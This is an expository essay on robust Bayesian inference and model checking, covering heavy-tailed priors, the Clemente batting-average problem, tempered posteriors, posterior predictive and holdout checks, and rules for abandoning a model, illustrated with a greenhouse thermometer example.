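A reading is the sum of the true setting and an error, so once the reading is known, any statement about the setting is also a statement about the error. If we swap the distributions of the setting and the error, the conclusions about them swap too. The statistician Philip Dawid used this symmetry in the 1970s. With t noise and a normal prior, a reading of 6 led to an estimate of 0.70 for the setting. With a t prior and normal noise, the expected error is 0.70, so the estimate of the setting is 5.30. The variance is 1.12 in both cases.

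A very large reading needs at least one large component, and the component with the heavier tail is much more likely to have been large. The model treats the reading as error and keeps its prior when the noise has the heavier tail, but accepts the reading and drops the prior when the prior has the heavier tail. O'Hagan and Pericchi report proofs that several kinds of model wholly or partly reject one source of information as the conflict between sources becomes extreme. The next table gives the four possible outcomes for a reading 20 degrees above the expected setting, with every curve centred and scaled as before.

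| Prior for the setting | Noise | Posterior after a reading of 20 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Mean 10, variance 0.5 | Compromise |
| Normal | t | Mean 0.2, variance 1.01 | Rejects the reading |
| t | Normal | Mean 19.8, variance 1.01 | Rejects the prior |
| t | t | Two equal peaks, near 0 and 20 | Keeps both |

In the last case, the mean is 10, as in the normal model, but the posterior density at 10 is almost 80 times lower than at either peak. Reporting only the mean hides the disagreement. The two peaks are arguably the best answer for an owner who doesn't know whether to suspect the thermometer or the heating, and they show that another measurement is needed.

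The owner selected one of these outcomes by choosing the tails before there was any reading to explain. All four models used the same reading, and none had information about whether the thermometer was broken. Two of them assign almost the same certainty to settings nearly 20 degrees apart. The posterior can't show which is right, because the difference comes entirely from an assumption about values that hardly ever appear in the data, as with the first greenhouse curve. A prior with a hard upper limit is an even stronger assumption, because no reading can move the estimate past that limit.

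The choice of tails matters less when surprising readings keep coming. With a normal prior and t noise, it takes about twenty readings of 20 to move the estimate most of the way from the prior towards them, because twenty large errors that agree are far less probable than one. As with the two thermometers, this assumes that the errors are independent.

### The Clemente problem

Rejecting an exceptional observation can make predictions worse, as an example from baseball shows. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) uses a well-known dataset of 18 major-league players from the 1970 season to predict each player's batting average for the rest of the season from his first 45 at-bats. An average over 45 at-bats is a noisy estimate of ability, so the usual Bayesian method treats the players as a group, gives their abilities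 a normal prior, and moves each player's average towards the group mean of 0.265.

The method's mean squared error is less than a third of the error from using each player's early average. But it moves every player's estimate by the same proportion, about four fifths of the way toward the group average. Roberto Clemente started with an average of 0.400, the method predicted 0.290, and he finished the season with 0.346. The statistician Bradley Efron named this the Clemente problem. Widening the normal prior does not solve it, because that would also weaken the correction for players who had merely been lucky.

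Pericchi and Perez replaced the normal prior with heavier-tailed ones, matched so that the middle half of each prior covered the same range. A double exponential prior, whose pull on an observation levels off at a fixed strength, raised the prediction for Clemente to 0.304 and cut the total squared error over all 18 players by 1%. A Cauchy prior, which has much heavier tails and a pull that fades with distance, raised the prediction to 0.314 and cut the error by 5%. Two fuller versions of the Cauchy model cut the error by 7%. Only the Cauchy-based models had 80% prediction intervals that included Clemente's final average.

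This is modest evidence for heavy tails, since it comes from one season and a player whom statisticians had already singled out as the exception. Heavier tails improved the prediction for Clemente but worsened it for Thurman Munson, whose poor start was mostly bad luck. He began at 0.178 and finished at 0.316; the normal prior predicted 0.245 and the Cauchy prior 0.238. Two standard methods for comparing models, which estimate how well each would predict data left out of the fit, gave the normal prior slightly better scores. A model with heavy tails more readily treats players as exceptional, and some of those players will turn out to be ordinary.

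### Limits of the heavy-tail results

A heavy-tailed prior may still affect a model's results after the data have overridden it. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* studies models that predict an outcome from several variables, with a prior on the strength of each variable's effect. If a t prior is centred far from the truth, the estimated effects eventually follow the data, but the prior still influences the estimated noise level, and therefore the reported uncertainty of every effect. This influence is small in large samples. It disappears with another prior the paper considers, which matches the normal curve over its central 95% and has tails that fall slightly faster than one over the distance from the centre.

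Neither of these priors works when the analyst was far too sure of the wrong value. As the width of a t prior shrinks towards zero, the prior becomes a spike that the data cannot overcome, however heavy its tails are relative to that width. The paper proposes a function whose tails level off at a positive constant. This handles both kinds of conflict, but the function has infinite total area, so it is not a true probability distribution. The paper also assumes throughout that the data can be trusted, so the prior should always give way in a conflict. That assumption is sensible for studying one problem at a time, but a surprising input is just when someone may doubt the data.

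The proofs mostly cover simple structures, such as a single unknown location, many locations, or a location and a scale. O'Hagan and Pericchi write that these results "do not begin to address" models as complex as those in routine practical use. In a model with hundreds of linked parameters, a surprising reading might be due to any of them, and the heaviest tail may belong to a parameter nobody had considered. The regression paper avoids this difficulty by giving each effect its own independent prior, and leaves the general case open. Analysts who build large models can still use heavy tails, but they have no general guarantee about which information the model will discard.

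### Giving all the data less weight

Some statisticians leave the tails alone and instead make the model learn less from its data. In a *tempered* posterior, they raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) × p(y | θ)^η

An η of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and an η of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Values in between have the same effect as using a smaller sample.

Tempering alone doesn't deal with an outlier. With η = 0.5, the normal greenhouse model gives an estimate of 2 and a variance of 0.67 after a reading of 6, and the variance would be the same after a reading of 0.5. For the six numbers above, the estimate stays at 5.5 and the interval widens to between 4.4 and 6.6, which still contains none of them. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors*, note that in large samples a single exponent for all the data changes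 the width of the posterior but not its location.

Tempering was designed for a different kind of failure. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated data for which the correct curve was a flat line at zero. Each point had a 50% chance of having ordinary noise and otherwise lay exactly at the origin, with no noise. The model assumed the same noise everywhere and allowed polynomials of up to degree 50. With 100 points, ordinary Bayes fitted a wiggly curve that predicted badly, even though about half of the points lay exactly on the correct line. When they removed the points at the origin, which made the model's noise assumption true, ordinary Bayes did very well.

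Their remedy, *Safe Bayes*, chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the observations in order and forms the tempered posterior from those seen so far. It then computes the surprisal of the next observation under each individual setting and averages these surprisals over the posterior. The method selects the η with the lowest total. Scoring individual settings matters because a blend of settings can predict well even when each one is far from the truth. In the polynomial example, Safe Bayes chose an η of about 0.4 and recovered good predictions. Grünwald and van Ommen caution that it is not yet clear how often real data cause this kind of trouble.

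Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive an exponent from an explicit tolerance for error. Ordinary Bayes asks which settings would produce exactly the data observed. Their *coarsened* posterior asks which settings would produce data close to those observed, where "close" has a chosen average size. When they measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

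η = 1 / (1 + n/α)

where n is the sample size and α is larger when the analyst expects less corruption. The effective sample size, n × η, can never exceed α.

They illustrate this with a test of whether a coin is fair, in which recording errors might shift the proportion of heads by about 0.02. That tolerance corresponds to an α of 1,250. If a million tosses produce 51% heads, and a fair coin and a biased one started out equally likely, ordinary Bayesian updating gives the biased coin a probability of practically 1. The coarsened posterior gives the million tosses the weight of about 1,248, which leaves a fair coin with a probability of about 96%. If the proportion is 56%, more than the expected errors could explain, the probability of a fair coin falls to about 0.3%.

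In return, the analyst accepts that the coarsened posterior never narrows to a point, however much data arrives, and that it is vaguer than necessary if the data were cleaner than expected. Ordinary tempering with a fixed η has the opposite weakness. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that once a sample is moderately large, the choice of η makes almost no difference to the model's predictions. The posterior concentrates on the same best setting whatever the η, and if the model is misspecified, the probabilities from that setting are still badly calibrated. Tempering can help in small samples, before the posterior concentrates.

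Protecting an estimate from one bad reading requires weights that differ between readings. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) describes a proposal to raise each observation's likelihood to its own exponent, with a prior over the exponents, so that an outlier can lose weight without affecting the rest. For normal noise, a smaller exponent changes the shape of the likelihood curve in the same way as a larger error variance, so the proposal is close to de Finetti's idea.

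Marusic and colleagues study a related method that replaces the logarithm of the likelihood with a loss function chosen to limit each observation's influence. One example is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the distance up to a threshold and linearly beyond it. With a threshold of 1 and a flat prior, the most probable centre for the six numbers is 1.8, and it would be the same if the 25.5 were 4 or a million. They show that for this kind of loss with an uninformative prior, about half of the data must be corrupted before the posterior can become arbitrarily wrong. With losses that stop growing altogether, the posterior can't become arbitrarily bad even if every observation is replaced. They consider this undesirable because the data can then no longer overturn anything.

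### When a non-Bayesian rule learns more

All of these methods change what goes into Bayes' rule or how strongly it acts. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that a learner with a misspecified model can do better by departing from the rule itself. Their learner moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer after each observation:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update

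The weight γ shrinks as observations accumulate, for instance as 1/n, but slowly enough that learning never stops. Psychologists proposed this rule in the 1960s to describe how people underreact to evidence. Researchers have usually treated this underreaction as a mistake.

The greenhouse with the faulty valve swings between 16 and 24 degrees, and each reading is equally likely to come from either temperature. Suppose the owner considers three bell curves of width 1, centred on 16, 20 and 24. Bayesian updating again converges on the curve at 20, the closest single curve. The conservative rule ends up putting half the probability on the curve at 16 and half on the curve at 24, so it predicts the readings correctly. Bervoets and colleagues prove that, in general, for a finite list of candidates, the conservative rule's predictions approach those of the best *mixture* of candidates, while Bayesian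 predictions approach those of the best single one. If one of the candidates is true, the conservative rule also converges on it.

Tempering shrinks each step in the logarithm of the odds, but the steps still add up in favour of the closest single candidate, so a tempered learner still becomes wrongly certain of that candidate, only later. The conservative rule averages the probabilities themselves, which repeatedly returns some belief to candidates that Bayes' rule would have eliminated. It also limits the damage from a single anomalous reading. If γ is 1/100, no observation can move the probability of any hypothesis by more than one percentage point.

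Better predictions don't always mean better beliefs about the cause. In one of their examples, there are two possible states of the world, and a signal appears two thirds of the time in the true one. The learner wrongly thinks it appears a tenth of the time in the true state and nine tenths in the other. A Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the conservative learner ends up giving the true state a probability of 7/24. If the learner instead thinks the signal appears nine tenths of the time in the true state and a tenth in the other, which is also wrong but points in the right direction, the Bayesian becomes certain of the true state and the conservative learner gives it a probability of 17/24.

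The theorem describes what happens after very many observations, and it assumes that the learner never meets an event that every candidate gave zero probability. The rule also can't supply an explanation missing from the list of candidates. If the list contains only thermostat settings of 20 and 22 degrees, no mixture of them will predict a run of readings at 30. The rule may still reveal that the list is inadequate, because a belief that never settles on one candidate is a sign that none of them is true, provided no two candidates make identical predictions. Bervoets and colleagues suggest making this a formal test of the model, but leave the choice of threshold and sample size to future work.

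## Testing a model against data it simulates

A posterior only compares the hypotheses in a model with one another, so it cannot show that all of them are bad. After the greenhouse reading of 30 degrees, the posterior strongly favoured a thermostat setting of 22 over one of 20, although the reading was almost impossible under both. Kim and Rockova (2023), in *Deep Bayes Factors*, make the same point about Bayes factors, which indicate the more plausible of two models but not whether either is compatible with the data.

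In a *predictive check*, the analyst simulates many datasets from the model and sees whether the real one looks unusual among them. This requires no rival model. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, disagree with statisticians who would never reject a model without an alternative. They point out that a consumer can refuse to buy a defective product even when the shop has no other.

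### Box, Rubin and a brain scan

In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed simulating from the prior by repeatedly drawing a parameter value from it and generating data with that value. In the greenhouse, half of the simulated readings would scatter around 20 degrees and half around 22. Only about one in three quadrillion would reach 30, so a real reading of 30 means the model fails the test, however confident its posterior is.

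A model can also fail Box's check when its only fault is a vague prior. Gelman and colleagues imagine 100 measurements with an average of 5.1 and a largest absolute value of 8.1. The model is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior lets its centre lie anywhere between −100,000 and 100,000. Most datasets simulated from that prior have largest absolute values in the tens of thousands, so 8.1 looks far too small. Yet the prior has almost no effect on the centre estimated from the data.

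In *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (1984), Rubin simulated from the posterior instead, as Irwin Guttman had suggested in 1967. In the example, the posterior puts the centre very close to 5.1. Gelman and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets from this posterior, and 149 had a largest value above 8.1, the largest value in the real data. The real value is therefore high but not surprising.

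The 1996 paper grew out of Andrew Gelman's doctoral work on brain scans, which reconstruct an image from gamma-ray counts in a ring of detectors. He measured the misfit with a chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared errors after dividing each by its expected variance. For one scan with 22,464 counts to fit, the statistic was about 30,000, and anything above 23,000 was clearly too high. But he could not have said whether a model that reduced it to 22,000 fit well enough, because the standard test requires the number of fitted parameters, and nobody knew how many a continuous image should count as. Gelman recalls in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014) that he thought of averaging over the posterior, and that his adviser, Rubin, recognised this as an instance of Rubin's own check. Several journals rejected the paper before it was published.

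### The procedure

The analyst first chooses a *discrepancy*, a number D(y, θ) computed from a dataset y and, if useful, the parameters θ. Rubin's version used the data alone, and Gelman and colleagues added the dependence on θ. The discrepancy might be the largest reading, or the total squared distance of the readings from the model's centre. The check then has four steps:

1. Fit the model to the data y and draw a parameter value θ from the posterior.
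2. Use θ to simulate a dataset y_rep of the same size as y.
3. Compute D(y_rep, θ) for the simulated data and D(y, θ) for the real data.
4. Repeat many times and count how often the simulated discrepancy is at least as large as the real one.

The proportion in step 4 estimates the *posterior predictive p-value*:

p = P(D(y_rep, θ) ≥ D(y, θ) | y) = ∫ P(D(y_rep, θ) ≥ D(y, θ) | θ, y) p(θ | y) dθ

A value near 0 means that the discrepancy in the real data is larger than almost all of those in data simulated from the fitted model, and a value near 1 means that it is smaller than almost all of them. The value is not the probability that the model is true. When a model passes the check, *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) describes the data only as consistent with the model.

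Gelman and colleagues recommend plotting the simulated data as well, because a plot can show where the misfit is. In one example they modelled deaths among people insured at ages 35 to 64, assuming that the death rate rises faster and faster with age. A chi-squared discrepancy gave an ambiguous p-value of 6.3%, but a plot showed that the simulated death rates were mostly higher than the real ones at the oldest ages. They thought the insurer had very likely screened out some older people at high risk.

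### Using the data twice

Given the six numbers 1.5, 2.6, 0.3, 0.9, 2.2 and 25.5, the heavy-tailed models described earlier could set aside 25.5. A predictive check should at least reveal that a normal model can't account for that number. A check on the largest value reveals this if the noise has a known standard deviation of 1.

Now suppose the noise level is unknown and has a standard vague prior. The six numbers have an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 9.8, nearly all of it due to the 25.5. The fitted curve is so wide that about a quarter of the datasets simulated from it contain a value of 25.5 or more. The p-value is therefore about 0.25, so the model passes.

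The first five numbers have an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.94. If we fit the same model to only these five, the predictive distribution for a sixth number is a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, centred on 1.5 with a scale of 1.02. Under this distribution, the probability of a value of 25.5 or more is about 10⁻⁵.

In the first fit, the outlier widened the distribution it was then checked against. Statisticians call this the *double use of the data*. A more extreme outlier would be no easier to detect. If the 25.5 were a million instead, the p-value would still be about 0.25. Moving an outlier further away raises both the average and the standard deviation, so no number in a set of six can be more than 2.04 standard deviations above the average, and the 25.5 is already 2.03 above.

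The problem can also occur without outliers. Suppose that in a model, four readings scatter around zero by an unknown amount, and we measure the discrepancy as the distance of their average from zero. If all four readings are a million, the model fits them with an enormous scatter, and the p-value is 0.12.

### The argument over calibration

A p-value is calibrated if, when the model is true, it falls below 5% in 5% of datasets, below 10% in 10% of them, and so on. Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, point out that there is no unique way to define a p-value for a model with unknown parameters. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura, in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, worked out how the various definitions behave in large samples. The posterior predictive p-value tends to bunch around 0.5, so the test rarely rejects true models but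 often fails to reject false ones. According to the summary of their result in *Asymptotic well-calibration of the posterior predictive p-value under the modified Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2025), this p-value is calibrated if the average value of the discrepancy in large samples is the same for every parameter setting. The largest of six readings doesn't meet this condition, because its average depends on both the centre and the spread.

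*Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson, 2014) shows that when the parameters really come from the prior, the p-value can have any distribution that is less variable than a uniform one in the convex order, and only those. Such a distribution can have a lump of probability just below 5%, so a true model can fail a 5% check more than 5% of the time, but at most 10% of the time.

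Gelman reports that he answered this criticism in 2007 by arguing that the p-value is a valid posterior probability whether or not it is uniformly distributed. In the six-number example, 0.25 is correct as a posterior probability because, if the noise is as large as the fitted model implies, about a quarter of new datasets will contain a value as high as 25.5. Gelman and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland debated, in part, whether the goal is to reject bad models at a fixed rate or to explore how a model misfits. But the p-value is little use to an analyst who wants to know whether the 25.5 belongs with the other five numbers, because the 25.5 has already widened the curve used to calculate it.

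Bayarri and Berger's remedy, the partial posterior predictive p-value, removes the information in the discrepancy from the data before fitting the model. It is calibrated, but it can be hard to compute, and the analyst has to redo it for each new discrepancy.

Others have proposed recalibration, which compares the p-value with the p-values of simulated datasets. This works for the six numbers. The p-value we obtained is only slightly above the lowest this check can give. If the numbers came from a normal curve, the p-value would be this low in about 6 datasets out of 100,000.

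### Holding some data back

A simpler remedy is to fit the model to one part of the data and check it on another. *Rejoinder* (2000), Bayarri and Berger's response to commentaries on their paper, records Michael Evans's view that this is the only way to avoid using the data twice. The user's guide for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, treats Box's and Rubin's checks as the same method, except that Box's conditions on no data and Rubin's on all of it. A holdout check falls between the two because it conditions on part of the data.

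Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2024), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, split the data into y_obs and y_new, fit the model to y_obs, and compute

p = P(D(y_rep) ≥ D(y_new) | y_obs, y_new)

where y_rep comes from the fitted model. They prove that this p-value is calibrated in large samples if the discrepancy is approximately normal. Jiawei Li and Jonathan Huggins developed the same check independently, and found that an earlier version of Moran and colleagues' method was not calibrated.

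Moran and colleagues also show that recalibration can fail where a holdout check succeeds. They fit a normal curve with a known spread to data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that averaging more observations doesn't make the average steadier, and they use the average as the discrepancy. An ordinary posterior predictive check compares the average of the data with simulated averages centred on almost the same number, so its p-value approaches 0.5 whether the data are normal or Cauchy. Recalibration makes the p-value uniformly distributed in both cases, which still doesn't distinguish them. A holdout check compares the averages of two separate samples. Under the normal model, these get closer as the samples grow. With Cauchy data they don't, so in the limit the check always rejects the model.

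Their next experiment used a regression with 50 data points and 100 coefficients. When the prior allowed very large coefficients, the model fitted the noise in the data and estimated the coefficients badly. The posterior predictive p-value stayed close to 0.5, so it failed to detect the overfitting. Two recalibrated versions also failed to detect it, but the holdout check rejected the overfitted models.

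The same thing happened with 100,000 *New York Times* articles. The model treats each article as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of word probabilities. For each of 1,000 test articles, Moran and colleagues used half of the words to estimate the mixture of topics and the other half for the check. The model began to fail the holdout check once it had more than 200 topics, but it passed the ordinary check even with 1,000. It also passed the holdout check when it had too few topics. They had seen this before with another kind of model, where having fewer components than the truth made the predictions so broad that real data did not stand out. A model whose predictions are too broad can therefore pass even on data that was not used to fit it.

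A third experiment fitted a linear model to data with curved relationships. The ordinary check rejected the model in 12.6% of trials and the holdout check in 63.2%. This is a large improvement, but the holdout check still failed to reject the wrong model in more than a third of trials.

Holding out data leaves less for fitting, and the result depends on which data are held out. In the calculation with five numbers, we held out the 25.5 because it already looked odd. If we held out three of the six numbers at random, the 25.5 would have an even chance of being used for fitting, where it would again inflate the spread.

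### Choosing a discrepancy

With a better discrepancy, we also don't need to hold out any of the six numbers. We can replace the largest value with its distance above the average, measured in sample standard deviations, as in one of the outlier tests in Grubbs's guide. For normal data, the distribution of this distance doesn't depend on the centre or the spread, so including the outlier when we estimate them doesn't distort the p-value. It is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, the same as after recalibration. This is six times the p-value from holding out the 25.5, because any of the six numbers could have been the outlier.

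Such discrepancies are not always available, and they may not measure what matters. Gelman and colleagues assume that virtually all models are wrong and choose discrepancies according to what the analyst wants to estimate. In one of their examples, models that reproduced a sample's total poorly also estimated the population total poorly, but could estimate the population median very well. A discrepancy based on the total would therefore reject models that could be suitable for estimating the median.

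Two versions of the same discrepancy can also give different results. A chi-squared statistic can measure the distance from the data to the model's predictions under either the best-fitting parameters or parameters drawn from the posterior. Gelman and colleagues describe a linear model with 250 observations and 200 parameters, where the same data lie three standard deviations above expectation by the first measure and only one by the second. The misfit is large compared with the 50 dimensions left after fitting but small compared with the 250 observations, and it may not affect any practical conclusion.

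Choosing a good discrepancy usually takes knowledge of both the model and the subject. In *CriticAL*, Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024) had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, read a description of the dataset and the statistical model's code, then write 24 discrepancies as short programs. Ordinary predictive checks determined which of them revealed a significant misfit. On artificial data with planted faults, this method found more of the faults than checks on the mean and variance did, at every rate of false alarms. For instance, when the data had heavy tails and the statistical model assumed a normal distribution, the language model proposed kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. In data on radon in houses, it compared basements with first floors and found misfits that did not appear when all the measurements were pooled.

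Li and colleagues corrected their p-values for the number of checks. Without a correction, a true model would have a 71% chance of failing at least one of 24 independent, calibrated checks at the 5% level. Gelman and colleagues see no need for a correction when several checks are used only to describe different aspects of a model. These positions are compatible, since a correction matters when a single failure will trigger some action.

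A computer can also search for the discrepancy on which the model does worst. Kim and Rockova train a classifier to tell real data from simulated data and treat a score far from one half as a sign of misfit. Barkhof and Aziz (2022), in *Statistical Model Criticism of Variational Auto-Encoders*, warn that a flexible enough search will eventually reject most models, because most are imperfect in some respect. They prefer to compare several models by how far each departs from the data in respects the user has chosen.

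### Why one input says little about the cause

Most of these discrepancies measure a pattern across many observations. A single reading has no spread, skewness or trend, so the only thing to check is where it lies.

Double use of the data is also most serious when there is only one reading. If the prior for the thermostat setting is flat and the noise level is known, the simulated readings are centred on the real one, and the p-value is 0.5 whatever the display shows. The owner's bell-curve prior, centred on 20 with a standard deviation of 1, reduces the problem somewhat. For a reading of 30, Box's check gives a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻¹³, while the posterior predictive check gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 30 million times as large.

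The owner can avoid this by checking a new reading against a model fitted to the old ones. The reading of 26 degrees got its probability of 10⁻⁹ this way, and it clearly fails the check. But that probability comes from the model alone, so it is the same whether the gardener has changed the heating or the thermometer is broken.

An hour of readings would help distinguish the possible causes. If the gardener has turned up the heating, the average will be high and the readings will vary as usual. If the thermometer has stuck at 26, the average will be just as high but the readings will not vary. If one reading was corrupted in transmission, the other 59 will look ordinary. However, a thermometer that always reads six degrees too high would produce the same numbers as a warmer greenhouse, and telling them apart would require a second instrument. A failed check also does not settle whether to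 keep using the model.

### Checking what a generative model produces

People who generate images with neural networks often don't sample from the exact model they trained. In a *variational autoencoder*, for example, an encoder turns an image into a range of plausible codes, each a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns a code back into an image. Training usually assumes that the codes follow a bell curve. But the codes of real images may form clusters with gaps between them, and a code from a gap can decode into a poor image. Engineers therefore often draw new codes from the distribution that real images produce, called the *aggregated posterior*.

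Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, a paper from September, adapt the holdout check to this two-stage procedure. They divide the data into a training set, an aggregation set and a holdout set, so that no item serves two purposes. The check then runs as follows:

1. Fit the model to the training set.
2. Encode the aggregation set to estimate the distribution of codes.
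3. Draw as many codes from that distribution as there are items in the holdout set, and decode them into a simulated dataset. The simplest way to draw a code is to pick a random item from the aggregation set and sample one of its plausible codes.
4. Compute the discrepancy for the simulated dataset and for the holdout set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and report how often the simulated discrepancy is at least as large.

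The first test was on probabilistic principal component analysis, a simple linear relative of the autoencoder. In the simulations, two hidden variables generated ten measurements per item. Each of the 500 trials used 5,000 items for training, 5,000 for aggregation and 1,000 held out, and the discrepancy was the average of all the measurements. When the hidden variables followed a bell curve, as the model assumed, the p-values were roughly uniform whether the codes came from the prior or from the aggregated posterior. When the hidden variables formed two clusters, data simulated from the prior failed almost every time, but the p-values for the aggregated posterior remained roughly uniform.

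The results for autoencoders were less clear. On artificial data with very heavy tails, the p-values piled up near 0 and 1, which could mean that the generated data were wrong or that errors in training and estimation had not averaged out. More elaborate autoencoders and a diffusion model did about as well. For daily returns of two American stock indices, Dutta and Moran counted how often both indices made extreme moves in the same direction. For handwritten digits, they measured how closely each image resembled a typical digit. In both cases the p-values were consistent with a uniform distribution when the codes came directly from encoded data. When they instead sampled the stock-market codes from a second network fitted to those codes, the p-values were no longer uniform.

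A pass shows that the generated data match the held-out data on the chosen discrepancy. Dutta and Moran's theorem covers discrepancies that average a score over all the items, and it requires the procedure to reproduce only that score's mean and standard deviation. The model's prior can still be wrong, as it was in the trials with two clusters. The procedure can also pass without creating anything new. If the encoder and decoder together copied every image perfectly, each simulated dataset would be a random selection from the aggregation set, and the procedure would pass as long as that set was much larger than the holdout set.

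The check also tests the generated data as a population, so it cannot assess a single strange input. In the digit experiment, the discrepancy was a score between 0.1 and 1, averaged over 2,000 held-out images. Replacing one image with television static would change the average by at most 0.00045. If somebody later gives the encoder a picture unlike anything in the training data, the check's p-value will contain no information about that picture.

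## When to abandon the model and what to put in its place

Suppose the greenhouse owner is sure that the gardener only sets the thermostat to 20 or 22 degrees, and gives every other setting a probability of exactly zero. If the gardener sets it to 25, even a thousand readings near 25 will not raise the probability of that setting, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. The owner instead becomes certain of 22, the closer of the two.

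If the owner then walks over and sees the dial pointing at 25, Bayes' rule gives no answer. Seeing 25 had zero probability under both listed settings, so applying the rule would mean dividing by zero.

### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised keeping probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or logically true. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland's assembly to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would allow one chance in a million that the moon is made of green cheese, because if he gave it zero probability, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change his mind. Likewise, if the greenhouse owner gives a setting of 25 one chance in a million, three readings of 25 make it the most probable setting, and a fourth takes it above 99%.

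Updating can also create zero probabilities. If the owner records as a fact that the greenhouse was at 26 degrees at noon, every other noon temperature gets probability zero, and ordinary updating cannot undo this if the thermometer turns out to be broken. It is safer to record that the display showed 26 degrees.

Cromwell's rule helps only with hypotheses that someone has listed. Weinstein's *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (2012) gives the example of someone who is certain that a coin is fair and so must still give the next toss a 50% chance of heads after seeing 100 heads. Adding every possible bias to the list solves that problem. But if the tosses then alternate perfectly between heads and tails, the posterior converges on a fair coin, because half of the tosses are heads. Adding alternation to the list fixes only that pattern. Weinstein compares listing every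 hypothesis in advance to making a chess player choose a complete strategy before the first move. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a prior that covers every computable theory, with more weight on simpler ones, but nobody can compute it.

### A second belief in reserve

Game theorists had to deal with zero-probability events because players sometimes have to decide what to believe after a move that nobody was supposed to make. In 1986 Roger Myerson proposed *conditional probability systems*, which specify a distribution for every event a person might learn of, including those with probability zero. These distributions must agree with Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) proposed *lexicographic beliefs*, a ranked list of distributions in which the second matters only where the first leaves a tie.

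*Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) describes a simple rule of this kind. A person updates the main distribution if it gave the event a positive probability, and otherwise updates a reserve distribution that covers what the main one leaves out. The greenhouse owner's main distribution could be split between 20 and 22 degrees, with a reserve that gives equal probability to every whole degree from 15 to 30. If the owner learns only that the dial is above 22, the updated reserve gives each setting from 23 to 30 a probability of one in eight.

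Such a rule changes nothing when an event was merely very improbable. The reading of 26 degrees had a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the fitted curve, so the owner would keep that curve and update it as usual.

### Ortoleva's rule

Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, extends the idea to improbable events. His example is an investor whose economic model gave a financial crisis a small but positive probability. After a crisis, the investor may suspect that the model was wrong from the start. In his rule, a person has a weight for each of several models and a threshold ε, and proceeds as follows:

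1. Choose the model with the largest weight and use it alone.
2. When an event occurs, look up the probability that this model gave it. If the probability is above ε, keep the model and update it by Bayes' rule.
3. If the probability is ε or lower, multiply every model's original weight by the probability it gave the event. Choose the model with the largest product, and update that model by Bayes' rule.

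With a threshold of zero, the person follows Bayes' rule until an event occurs that the current model had given zero probability, and only then chooses a model again. At least one model on the list must have given that event a positive probability.

Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and two models have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If they gave probabilities of 0.005 and 0.3 to the event, the first model fails the test. Multiplying each model's weight by its probability gives 0.004 and 0.06, so the person switches to the second model. If the probabilities were 0.005 and 0.015, the first model still fails, but the products are 0.004 and 0.003, so the person chooses it again. At these weights, the second model replaces the first only if it gave the event more than four times the probability that the first did.

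A standard Bayesian would use both models throughout and average their predictions by weight. The table compares the two methods and includes a third case, in which the first model passes the test. The last two columns give the forecast probability that the event will happen again, assuming each model assigns a repeat the same probability it assigned the first occurrence.

| Event's probability under the two models | Ortoleva's rule | Bayesian's new weights | Repeat: Ortoleva's rule | Repeat: Bayesian |
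|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 and 0.3 | Switches to the second | 6% and 94% | 30% | 28% |
| 0.005 and 0.015 | Tests the first and keeps it | 57% and 43% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.02 and 0.9 | Keeps the first without a test | 8% and 92% | 2% | 83% |

In the first case, the Bayesian and the person using the threshold end up with nearly the same forecast, but the Bayesian was much less surprised because they had given the event a probability of 0.064. The third case shows the weakness of a fixed threshold. The second model is now by far the better one, but the person doesn't consider it because the first model gave the event a probability of 0.02, which is above the threshold. They would consider it if the event happened again, because the first model gives the pair of events a probability of only 0.0004.

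Ortoleva thinks using one model at a time is realistic, though he concedes that it looks irrational. Estimating many models takes a lot of work, and people may prefer a simple account. He also cites Gilboa and Samuelson, who found that considering complex theories can lead people to overfit their data and predict worse.

Another problem with the threshold is that even an ordinary record is improbable if it is detailed enough. Two greenhouse readings of 20.0 in a row have a probability of only 0.16%, so they would fail a test at 1%. This does little harm if the owner then compares the models and chooses the same one again, but it would do great harm if failing the test meant discarding the model.

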